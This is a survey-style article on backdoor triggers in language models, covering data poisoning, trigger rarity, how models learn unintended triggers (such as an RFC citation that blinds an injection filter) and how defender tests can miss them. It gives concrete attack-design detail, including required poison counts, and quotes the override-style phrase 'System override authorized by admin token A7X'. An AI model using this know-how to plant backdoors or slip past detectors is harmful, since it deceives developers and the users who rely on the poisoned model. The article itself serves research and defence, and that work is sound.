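# Backdoor triggers in language models: why they are hard to design by hand, and how fixed, learned and semantic triggers differ

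## What is a backdoor trigger, and how is one judged?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has trained into a language model. If the input has a certain feature, called the *trigger*, the model produces a planted behaviour, called the *payload*; otherwise it behaves normally. A trigger can be a nonsense word, a grammatical construction or a subject of conversation. Payloads range from a wrong label on a film review to harmful answers that the model would otherwise refuse, though researchers often pick harmless ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses eight backdoors, each with three random words as its trigger. One switches the output to German, one puts it in capitals, and one makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB".

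A model learns such a rule from its training examples. Developers first pre-train it on a vast body of text and then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of inputs paired with the outputs they want. Anyone who slips altered examples into this material *poisons* it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three steps: choosing a trigger, typically something infrequent; adding it to some of the training examples and changing their outputs to the planted one; and training on the altered and unaltered examples together. The *poison rate* is the share of training examples that have been altered.

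### The goal in symbols

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write $g(x, t)$ for the text that results from applying trigger $t$ to input $x$. If the trigger is a word, $g$ inserts the word. If it is a style, $g$ rewrites the whole of $x$ in that style. The clean training set consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is the proper output, and the poisoned set of pairs $(g(x, t), y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the planted output. Training then looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make both kinds of output likely:

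$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ -\sum_{\text{clean}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta) \; - \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \log p(y^* \mid g(x,t), \theta) \right]$$

The clean sum trains the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs, and the poisoned sum trains it to produce the payload on triggered texts. The trigger $t$ appears only inside $g(x, t)$, so training uses the finished texts but not the rule the designer followed to make them. Any feature that distinguishes the altered texts from the clean ones can therefore lower the loss. The formula also has no term for texts that resemble $g(x, t)$ without containing the full trigger, unless the designer adds some to the clean set.

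A trigger that is a topic needs slightly different notation because there is no text to insert. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) defines the trigger as a set of instructions that fit a description, such as "discussing Joe Biden". The designer selects inputs from that set without changing their wording.

### An invented example, with numbers

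Suppose a company trains a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative. It has 10,000 training reviews, half of each kind. Someone wants negative reviews to pass as positive whenever they contain the sentence "We saw it at the harbour cinema on Friday". This person takes 300 of the negative reviews, adds the sentence to each and changes the labels to positive. The poison rate is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. Testing the finished model on fresh reviews gives these results:

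| Test inputs | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary reviews, half of each kind | 930 correct labels | Clean accuracy: 93% |
| 500 negative reviews plus the full trigger sentence | 480 positive labels | Attack success rate: 96% |
| 500 negative reviews as written | 30 positive labels | False activation rate: 6% |
| 500 negative reviews plus "We saw it on Friday" | 450 positive labels | False activation rate on near-misses: 90% |

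*Clean accuracy* is performance on inputs without the trigger. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears; Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, give it as a simple fraction, triggered inputs that yield the planted output over all triggered inputs. The *false activation rate* is the share of inputs without the intended trigger on which the payload appears anyway. (Only negative reviews can count towards it here, because "positive" is the right answer for a positive review.)

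This backdoor scores well on clean accuracy and attack success rate, but a negative review that mentions seeing the film on a Friday is likely to set it off by accident. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this fault because an ordinary test set contains so few such reviews. If four of the 1,000 test reviews mention a Friday outing, misfires on all four lower accuracy by only 0.4 of a percentage point. The 6% error rate doesn't reveal it either, since a classifier with no backdoor makes mistakes at about that rate. The attack success rate misses it because every input in that test contains the whole trigger. The fault shows up only on *near-miss examples*, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

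A backdoored model can also respond to fragments of its trigger. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a small language model of the time, to respond to a long sentence about seeing a movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean film reviews was 93.41%, against 93.46% for a clean model, and the attack success rate was 95.97%. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" produced the payload 94.41% of the time, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" did so 92.65% of the time. A fragment that mentioned only the nearby cinema produced it 39.59% of the time. On a clean model, the rate was below 7% for all of these insertions. Yang and colleagues proposed the average rate over several such fragments as a standard measure, which they called the "false triggered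 rate".

A false activation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were tested. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), on models that operate software tools, reports rates of 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and 0.3% or less for combinations of two or more words. The test inputs were 5,000 general-purpose queries, most of which presumably look nothing like the trigger. The rates are thus a good estimate of how often the backdoor would misfire in everyday use, but they reveal little about how precisely the model distinguishes the trigger from similar text. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses a harder test. It takes a trigger that cites a section of a numbered internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and varies it piece by piece. The 42 test prefixes include some with different standard numbers, sections or standards bodies.

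Some triggers fail even without near-misses. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, for each candidate trigger. With phrases in the style of a system prompt, such as "You are a SQL expert...", the payload appeared on 94–95% of inputs with the trigger and 0–18% of inputs without it. With fragments of medical text, such as "mmHg, pulse", the payload appeared on 28–29% of inputs without the trigger. A model poisoned with no trigger condition produced the payload 32% of the time, so the medical phrases barely restricted when it appeared.

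The attack success rate also has weaknesses. A clean model may give the planted answer on some triggered inputs too, so Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, subtract the clean model's rate. When the output is free text, researchers must also decide what counts as the payload. Iwahana and colleagues use 99 test prompts and count an answer as harmful whenever a keyword search finds no refusal. Yan and colleagues, whose payload is a slanted tone, had ChatGPT rate each response as positive, neutral or negative. Percentages measured in such different ways are hard to compare across papers.

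Beyond these rates, three broader qualities matter in a trigger. *Generalisation* is how far activation extends beyond the exact triggers in the training data. *Controllability* is how precisely the designer can decide which inputs activate the backdoor. *Stealth* is how hard the trigger is to notice in the training data, the input or the trained model.

### Four kinds of trigger

Take the review "The film is well shot, but the script is dull."

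A *fixed-token trigger* is a word, string or phrase that is identical each time. A standard example is the meaningless "cf", as in "The film is cf well shot, but the script is dull." The trigger can also be a common word; *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives the example "entirely". Some designs require several words to occur together.

A *pattern trigger* is a handwritten rule about form, which the designer applies by rewriting the text. If the rule requires the sentence to open with a subordinate clause, the review becomes "Although the film is well shot, the script is dull." Other rules require biblical or Shakespearean style. Layout can also be the trigger, as in one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) that uses altered option labels in multiple-choice questions.

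With a *learned trigger*, an optimisation procedure or a generating model chooses the words. For example, a search among synonyms might produce "The picture is finely shot, but the script is drab", where the trigger is the combination of words rather than any single one. Learned triggers differ from the other kinds in how the words are chosen, so a search can still produce a phrase that stays the same every time.

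A *semantic trigger* is a topic, entity or meaning that occurs in ordinary input, such as the topic of artificial intelligence in "The film about artificial intelligence is well shot, but the script is dull." The sentiment experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* uses AI-related text as the trigger and the label "negative" as the payload. Users can activate such a backdoor even if no one has altered their text.

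Near-misses differ by kind of trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses "Nadir protocol:" as a decoy for the fixed phrase "Zenith protocol:". For a topic, the near-miss is a neighbouring topic. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares a string and a topic as triggers for the same whale-related behaviour. The topic is classical music, and the training data include prompts about other genres and artists, paired with normal answers.

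### "Syntactic" and "semantic"

Researchers do not agree on what these two words mean, and the disagreement can make results look contradictory when they concern different things.

Iwahana and colleagues use "syntactic trigger" to mean a grammatical template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call a backdoor "syntactically-triggered" when it responds to specific tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Neither of their two examples involves grammar. One spreads a set of chosen words across the prompt, so it is a fixed-token trigger. The other relies on optimisation, so it is a learned trigger.

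The term "semantic" is used even less consistently. Das and colleagues use it for topics such as a politician or a company. In *BadNL* (2020), "semantic-preserving" describes a change that leaves the input's meaning intact, and the trigger itself may be a single inserted word. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the trigger is a meaning, a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene that can be worded in many ways. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), Cui, Yuan and colleagues apply "semantic-level" to grammar and style, apparently to distinguish them from single tokens. The "semantic triggers" in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* are combinations of ordinary keywords.

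Paraphrasing the input usually distinguishes a semantic trigger, in the sense of a topic or meaning, from a keyword combination or a grammatical template. The topic or meaning is still there after free rewording, but the keywords or template may well be gone.

Zhao and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean that an attack method works across datasets, tasks and model designs, which is different from how widely one trained backdoor activates.

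### Who plants a backdoor, and what they control

An attacker who can only contribute data has the least control. Yan and colleagues imagine someone who releases a dataset or works for an annotation service, adds a small number of examples and has no say over the training. Developers can inspect the examples, so the poison rate has to stay low and each one has to look passable. The attacker also cannot measure false activation on the finished model and then correct it.

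The publisher of a fine-tuned model is much freer. As Cui and colleagues point out, users receive the model but never see the poisoned data, so the publisher can choose any poison rate, and can test and retrain the model before release. But the publisher cannot control what users do with the model afterwards. In one of their tests, a word trigger planted with a small set of film reviews had an attack success rate of 100%, which fell to 16.81% after further training on a larger clean set. When the trigger was planted with the larger set and the model was then trained on the smaller one, the rate stayed at 100%.

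The model's builder controls everything up to release. Das and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly kept the poison rate at 5% or lower because they had an outsider in mind, whereas a builder may poison much or all of the data. Builders can also plant triggers for innocent reasons. During pre-training, the makers of Gaperon-8B, an open language model, planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that switches the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this trigger to trace how a trigger works inside a network.

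Iwahana and colleagues distinguish defenders who train the model, and so can examine the training data, from those who download it and have only its parameters.

The labels also matter if someone might read the data. In the harbour-cinema example, the poisoned reviews were negative but labelled "positive", so a careful reader could spot the mismatch. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the designer adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive and leaves the labels alone. The model is then less likely to learn the trigger, because the praise in the review is enough to predict the label. Cui and colleagues found clean-label poisoning less effective than dirty-label poisoning on BERT. The distinction is less clear for models that write free text, because a response can answer the question properly and still carry the payload. The poisoned examples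 of Yan and colleagues, for instance, are valid but slanted answers to real instructions.

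## Why do rare words make strong triggers?

Some early text backdoors used triggers that read quite naturally. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) used the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and two longer versions of it. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, on 10,000 film reviews. They put the sentence at a random place in 50 to 500 negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within about one percentage point of the clean model's 84.5%.

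Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used the meaningless strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" instead. Their attacker publishes a pre-trained model, and the victim then fine-tunes it on clean data, which might erase the backdoor. In tests on BERT, the backdoor mostly survived, except in spam filtering. There, a crude version of the attack got 97% of spam through, but the filter's score on clean mail fell from 99 to 41, which any user would have noticed. A more careful version kept the filter working but got only 58% through. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the trigger could not outweigh the strong signs of spam in these emails, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers.

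*BadNL* compared triggers of three sizes: a misspelt word, a whole word such as "first", and a fixed sentence such as "practice makes perfect". In the main tests, the researchers added a poisoned copy of every training example, so half of the combined data was poisoned. They later found that far less poisoned data was enough.

| Study | Trigger | Task | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
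| Dai and Chen | Five-word sentence | Film reviews | 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 58%, 82%, 97% |
| Dai and Chen | Fifteen-word sentence | Film reviews | 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 78%, 95%, 98% |
| Kurita and colleagues | One rare string | Film reviews | 50% | 100% |
| Kurita and colleagues | Three rare strings | Toxic comments | 50% | 100% |
| Kurita and colleagues | Thirty rare strings | Spam | 50% | 58% |
| *BadNL* | Misspelt last word | Film and product reviews | 50% | 92–99.8% |
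| *BadNL* | Fixed word or sentence | Film reviews, five ratings | 2% | 100% |

The rows don't give a fair ranking of the triggers, since the models, tasks and poison rates differ. The figures for Kurita and colleagues also come from a setting where the attacker could use the victim's training data to prepare the attack.

### How training treats a rare word

A rare string such as "cf" appears in the poisoned examples and hardly ever in the clean ones. Each poisoned example moves the model's parameters towards the rule "cf means positive", and almost no clean example moves them back, so a few consistent examples can be enough to teach the model the rule. Clean accuracy barely drops because the rule has little effect on reviews that don't contain "cf".

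With "the" as the trigger, every clean negative review that contains "the" is evidence against the planted rule. If the model learns the rule anyway, it will mislabel those reviews.

Rarity also helps a backdoor survive later training. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. If a token rarely appears in the fine-tuning data, its embedding changes very little. Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings partly for this reason, and expected fine-tuning to overwrite a rule about a word like "the". But when the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the attack success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 63%.

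These advantages depend on how rare the trigger is in the data for the task, so a familiar word can have them too. Kurita and colleagues repeated the film-review attack with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. The names are familiar, but film reviews seldom mention them. The success rate was again 100%, and clean accuracy was 92%.

More recent work shows that a model can learn a trigger from few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The experiment didn't test rarity, but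 rarity would explain the result, because no amount of clean text without the trigger provides evidence against the rule that gibberish follows it.

### A rare and a common word compared

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) counts words in several collections of chatbot conversations. In one, WildChat, "you" appears in 62.3% of the English rounds of conversation and "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, in 0.0042%. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million clean rounds with these frequencies, and an attacker adds 1,000 rounds that contain the trigger and the payload.

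| | "petrichor" | "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rounds with the word | 42 | 623,000 |
| Poisoned rounds with the word | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of all rounds with the word that contain the payload | 96% | 0.16% |
| Clean rounds that misfire if the word always produces the payload | 42 (0.004%) | 623,000 (62%) |

A model that predicts from the word alone and fits the data as closely as possible will produce the payload 96% of the time after "petrichor" and 0.16% of the time after "you". To reach 96% with "you", the attacker would have to add almost 15 million poisoned rounds, fifteen times the amount of clean data. The model would then also produce the payload in about 60% of ordinary conversations.

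The example assumes that the word is the only clue. If "you" always appeared in an odd position in the poisoned rounds, the model could learn to respond to that position. The attack might then succeed, but with a different trigger from the one the attacker intended.

### The general result

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved a more general version of this trade-off. They treat each input as a point in space, which can be the original data or an embedding of it. The trigger is a fixed shift that moves a point from one place to another, and every shifted point gets the attacker's label. They then derive a minimum for the damage to clean performance:

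$$r_{\text{clean}} \;\ge\; C_1\,(\rho\, g)^{\beta} \;-\; C_2\,(r_{\text{poisoned}})^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Here $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the poisoned model's expected loss on clean inputs, compared with ideal predictions, and $\rho$ is the poison rate. $g$ measures how densely clean data fill the region that the trigger reaches. It is the lowest density of clean non-target examples within a small ball that the trigger shifts away from the non-target class average. $r_{\text{poisoned}}$ is the ordinary error in learning the poisoned dataset. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the clean data and the size of the ball, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the loss function.

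For many standard learning methods, $r_{\text{poisoned}}$ shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The first term remains, so the attacker can't avoid this loss by supplying more data at the same poison rate. The loss rises with both $\rho$ and $g$. A similar bound applies to triggered inputs, except that $1-\rho$ replaces $\rho$. A trigger in a region where clean data is dense therefore harms both of the attacker's aims, and changing the poison rate reduces one harm only by increasing the other. If we use word frequency as a proxy for $g$ and set $\beta$ to 1, this minimum loss is about 15,000 times as high for "you" as for "petrichor".

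That figure is only an analogy, because the proof depends on assumptions that text may not meet:

- The trigger must shift every input by the same amount and in the same direction. Inserting one word into different sentences need not do so, even in the space of embeddings.
- The density of clean data must fall steadily with distance from the class average, at least far from it, as in a bell curve.
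- The loss must change smoothly with the prediction, and must grow by at least a certain amount as the prediction gets worse.
- The attacker can alter the data but not the training procedure.

The researchers tested the theory on synthetic points and images, not on text. With synthetic points, the backdoor worked best when the shift was in the direction where clean data varied least. With small photographs, they used a square patch as the trigger. When they raised its pixel value from 15 to 30 on a scale of 255, accuracy on triggered images rose from 87% to 99%, and clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%.

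The theory predicts that an attack can succeed with even a tiny shift in a direction where clean data don't vary at all. A string that never occurs in clean text seems to be the closest equivalent in language. But the theory doesn't explain why 250 documents are enough. Its results on successful attacks assume that the poison rate stays fixed as the dataset grows, and the researchers leave open what happens when the rate shrinks towards zero.

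### Does frequency matter in practice?

Tests on real models mostly support this account. *BadNL* uses a change of tense as one of its triggers. The rare form "will have been losing" worked almost perfectly on long film reviews. The present perfect, which appears in 44% of those reviews, lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy by about 10%. In a second set of reviews, where only 5.3% contained the present perfect, it lowered the success rate by just 0.5%. The two tests also used different kinds of model, so frequency may not fully explain the difference. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that "cf" and "ek" rarely misfired, whereas "here" often produced the payload on ordinary inputs.

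Once a word is already rare, making it rarer matters less. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 96 words, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training samples, by varying one word in an otherwise fixed line of code. Across three models that summarise code, rarer words tended to have higher attack success rates, but the correlations were weak, from −0.11 to −0.40, and only two of the three were statistically significant. Greek letters and emojis that never appeared in the training data beat the average success rate in 17 of 18 runs, and no run misfired more than once.

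The same paper concludes that rarer words also misfire less, but its figures for the 96 words don't support this. The correlation between frequency and false activation was slightly negative, which would mean rarer words misfired more. There were so few misfires that I would put little weight on this correlation.

A whole phrase can fail as a trigger even when it is rare. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) planted triggers in language models that read genetic sequences. One model splits DNA into six-letter tokens, so it reads a twelve-letter trigger as two tokens. The researchers removed this pair from the clean training data to make the full trigger as rare as possible, but the model did not learn the backdoor at any poison rate up to 2%.

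The trigger's second token was the third most common in the data. It occurred about 31 million times in natural sequences and only about 27,000 times in the trigger, and the model's prediction of what came next depended mainly on that token. Two triggers with much rarer final tokens worked at a poison rate of about 1% or less. A fourteen-letter trigger based on the same natural motif worked in another model, which reads DNA one letter at a time. So a phrase can be rare as a whole and still fail because of how a particular model splits it into tokens. Common parts don't always ruin a trigger, though, and Dai and Chen's sentence worked even though it consisted entirely of everyday words.

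Extreme rarity wasn't ideal in this experiment either. Of the triggers that worked, the one absent from every genome in the data needed the most poisoned examples. Rarity also doesn't guarantee precision. The medical fragments in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* were rare in general text but barely restricted the payload.

### The price of rarity

A reader will probably notice that "cf" is out of place in a film review. Software can look for such strings too, for example with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Kurita and colleagues showed another way to find them. They added each word in the vocabulary to sample texts, recorded how often it changed the label, and plotted that rate against the word's frequency. In the models for film reviews and toxic comments, the triggers stood out as rare words with an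 unusually strong effect. They were harder to pick out in the spam model, where the attack was weaker.

Someone also has to insert a rare string every time. A spammer can do this because they write the message, but an attacker who wants to affect other people's ordinary requests can't expect them to type "cf". Rarity can also stop a backdoor from spreading through distillation, in which developers train a new model on an old one's outputs. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) finds that backdoors transfer more readily if their trigger tokens are frequent in the distillation data.

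More natural trigger words disrupt a text less, but they can make the attack less reliable. *BadNL* replaced the fixed trigger word with words that suited each review, and varied how closely the replacement followed the context. When the replacement stayed close to the fixed word, the attack success rate on film reviews was almost 100%. A halfway setting reached about 95–96% with the trigger at the start or end of the review. When the context alone determined the word, the rate fell to 50.3%, no better than chance with two labels. Ten people also compared original and altered texts, scoring them from 0 for a significant change in meaning to 2 for none. Word triggers that suited the context scored about three times as high as fixed ones.

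An ordinary sentence used as a trigger reads well and its exact wording is rare, but its parts are not. Tests by Yang and colleagues showed that some fragments of such a sentence set off the backdoor almost as often as the whole sentence, and any reviewer might write those fragments.

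## Why does a model learn a different trigger from the one its designer chose?

Suppose every poisoned example opens with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard, and no clean example does. The designer intends the whole phrase to be the trigger, but the examples fit many other rules equally well. The payload could depend on the letters "RFC", on "per" as the first word, on a section number, on any technical citation, or on any opening that looks out of place.

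Let $P$ be the set of poisoned inputs and $C$ the set of clean ones, and let a rule $h$ give 1 for "payload" and 0 for "normal". A rule fits the training data perfectly if

$$h(x) = 1 \text{ for all } x \in P \quad \text{and} \quad h(x) = 0 \text{ for all } x \in C.$$

Two rules that both fit the examples can differ only on texts outside $P$ and $C$, so the designer's examples don't determine which one the model learns. That depends on the model's existing parameters, how it splits text into tokens and chance events in training.

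### From one citation to all of them

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows what one model learned from this phrase. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained for one task and added to a larger model. The adapter in this paper turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, into a security filter. The filter labels a prompt INJECTION if it contains an attempt to override a system's instructions, and BENIGN otherwise. The clean training set had 546 prompts. The poisoned examples were injection prompts with the RFC phrase in front and the label BENIGN. The design included no near-misses.

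With 10 poisoned examples or fewer, the backdoor didn't work. As the number increased from 15 to 24, the average attack success rate rose from 31% to 94%, and with 25 it reached 100%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout. The success rate varied most between runs in the middle of this range. With 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, which determined which prompts were poisoned, the adapter's initial parameters and the order of the examples.

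The next test put each of 42 prefixes in front of the injection prompts in the test set and counted how many of those prompts were classified as BENIGN. Each column below describes one adapter.

| Prefix | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
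| Other technical authorities with a section | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Other technical authorities without a section | 6% | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The other authorities were ISO, OWASP, CWE and NIST, which all publish technical standards or security references. "Per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" has the same form as the trigger, but citations like it rarely activated the backdoor. Removing the section from an RFC citation made little difference, and adding one to an ISO citation made none. The model had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. The categories don't separate "RFC" from the number, so "RFC" alone might have been enough.

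The paper calls this token-level generalisation, but the model learned a looser rule than an exact token match. With 50 poisoned examples, the phrase triggered the backdoor every time, whether it was written in capitals, in lower case or without the space in "RFC 8472".

The rule also seems to broaden as the number of poisoned examples rises. With 15 or 20, other RFC citations with a section triggered the backdoor roughly half to two-thirds as often as the trained phrase did. With 25 or 50, they triggered it more than 90% as often. The paper suggests that the model first memorises something close to the literal phrase and later simplifies it to "RFC".

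A simpler explanation also fits, in which the rule stays the same throughout and other RFC citations push the model towards the payload slightly less than the exact phrase does. Those citations would then often fail to trigger the payload while the backdoor is weak, but rarely once it is strong. Either way, a designer can't use a low poison count to get a precise trigger here, because the backdoor then fails on about half of the inputs that contain the full phrase.

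### The same examples, a different rule

The paper also reports a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from another developer, with 25 poisoned examples. The trained phrase worked 97% and 90% of the time in two runs and 30% in a third. In the two successful runs, other RFC citations with a section worked only 21–26% of the time, less often than citations of ISO and the other authorities.

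The model had learned to respond to "per" at the start of the prompt. Prefixes that began with these letters worked 84–90% of the time, and all others averaged 6–10%. One of the random phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 85–90% of the time. According to the paper, Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is the same "per" that opens the trigger. The trained phrase worked only 5–8% of the time when written in capitals. In the unsuccessful run, prefixes that began with "per" worked 25% of the time and the rest 10%, so the preference probably comes from the model rather than the random seed.

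The statistical account of rarity depends on how often a feature appears in the clean data for the task, so it can hold even though "per" is a common English word. Presumably hardly any of the 546 prompts began with "per". If so, "RFC" and an initial "per" were about equally reliable clues, and rarity wouldn't favour either. The paper can't explain why the two models learned different triggers, but it suggests three possible causes: the tokenisers, how often the words appeared in each model's pre-training data, and a preference for early positions.

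A second trigger phrase, "System override authorized by admin token A7X", consists mostly of ordinary words. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 25 poisoned examples gave it an average success rate of 79%, against 100% for the RFC phrase. In one run, the full phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing "authorized" to "approved" or "A7X" to "A7Z" reduced this only to 78%, while putting everything in capitals reduced it to 42%. The prefixes from the first experiment averaged no more than about 3% in any category.

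The paper concludes that the model learned a combination of several words because the phrase contained no single rare word to rely on. The evidence for this is weaker than for the RFC rule. Each variant keeps nearly the whole phrase, and the paper reports no results for shorter pieces such as "system override" or "admin token". "A7Z" also shares its first two characters with "A7X", so the model may have relied partly on those. The results show that the rule didn't extend to technical citations, but one part of the phrase might still have been enough to activate the backdoor.

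### What a defender's test prefixes can miss

These differences matter to anyone who downloads an adapter and wants to check it. The paper's detector assumes that the defender knows the adapter's task but not the trigger. The defender puts each of $m$ candidate prefixes in front of known injection prompts and records $r_p$, the share that pass as BENIGN with prefix $p$. Two numbers summarise the results:

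$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \text{mean}.$$

If only one candidate works, the gap is large and the mean small. If many work, the mean is large too. If the trigger rule were so broad that every prefix activated it, the mean would be near 1 and the gap near 0, so the detector uses both numbers.

In the main test, the detector had to distinguish 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. It caught all 30 when the candidates included five other RFC citations but not the exact trigger. With no RFC citations among the candidates, it caught 25 using the gap and 26 using the mean. All the missed adapters had been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor. There were no false alarms, but only because the thresholds came from the same four clean adapters. Other clean adapters might well have exceeded them.

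The detector didn't need RFC citations because other citations still weakly activated the backdoor. One ISO citation activated it 35–38% of the time on the adapters trained with 25 and 50 poisoned examples. On Llama, a set without RFC citations worked as well as the full set because many of its prefixes happened to begin with "per".

The trigger made of ordinary words had no such neighbours. When the candidates included neither the phrase nor its variants, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one had a gap of 0.029, so the gap could not separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. The mean clearly flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

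A defender therefore needs candidate triggers close to the rule the model learned, which may not be close to the phrase the attacker wrote. Someone who suspected an RFC trigger and tried only "see RFC 2119" would probably find the Qwen backdoor but could miss the one in Llama.

The paper also tests a method that needs no prefixes and measures how unevenly training changed the different parts of the adapter. This method separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did little better than chance on the 7-billion version, where the random seed affected the measure more than the poison did. Even when the method works, it doesn't identify the trigger.

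### Parts, order and close relatives

Other studies have similarly examined the parts of triggers. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, inserted "James Bond" into 150 training examples and changed their labels, for instance from positive to negative in film reviews. They then tested the models on classification tasks not used in training.

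*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in a tiny experimental model by changing only parameters in its lookup memory, which has entries for runs of two or three consecutive tokens. The trigger consisted of six tokens that never occurred in ordinary inputs.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested triggers that make chat models answer harmful requests. They tried ten alternatives to each trigger, with 50 requests per alternative.

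| Study | Model | Full trigger | Incomplete or altered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivapiromrat and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | "James Bond": 87% | "James": 43%; "Bond": 41% |
| Fogel and colleagues | Experimental model | Six tokens: 97% | First five: 80%; first four: 12%; reversed: 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | "BadMagic": 70% | "BadMag": 66%; "Magic": 36%; "gic": 32% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | "BadMagic": 50% | "BadM": 48%; "Magic": 18%; "gic": 6% |
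| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | "Discussing OpenAI": 66% | "OpenAI": 64%; "Discuss": 42% |

In each study, some incomplete version of the trigger worked, but the studies differ on how much of it was needed, partly because their baselines differ. In the "James Bond" experiments, inserting "Tom Jerry", a name that was not a trigger, gave the planted label about 20% of the time. "James" alone added about 23 percentage points to that baseline, and the full name added 67. Each half of the name had roughly a third of the full effect, whereas "RFC" and a number had nearly all the effect of the full citation.

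Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's influence hardly depends on its wording, because other words can also activate the backdoor. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, since all the alternatives they tested are pieces of the original trigger. They also don't report how often the models answered requests without a trigger in this test. On Llama 2, "gic" may have worked 32% of the time simply because the model answered about that many requests anyway. On Qwen, "gic" worked only 6% of the time, so answers the model would have given anyway can hardly explain the 48% for "BadM". With 50 requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

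Word order mattered in two of the studies, probably for different reasons. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that "Bond James" worked much less well than "James Bond". In the experimental model, reversing the trigger or shuffling its tokens disabled it completely. Much of this is because the model's memory depends on runs of two or three consecutive tokens. The full six-token trigger contains nine such runs. Its first five tokens contain seven, and its first four contain five, which was rarely enough. The reversed trigger contains none of the original runs. A backdoor spread across an ordinary model's parameters doesn't have this built-in dependence on order.

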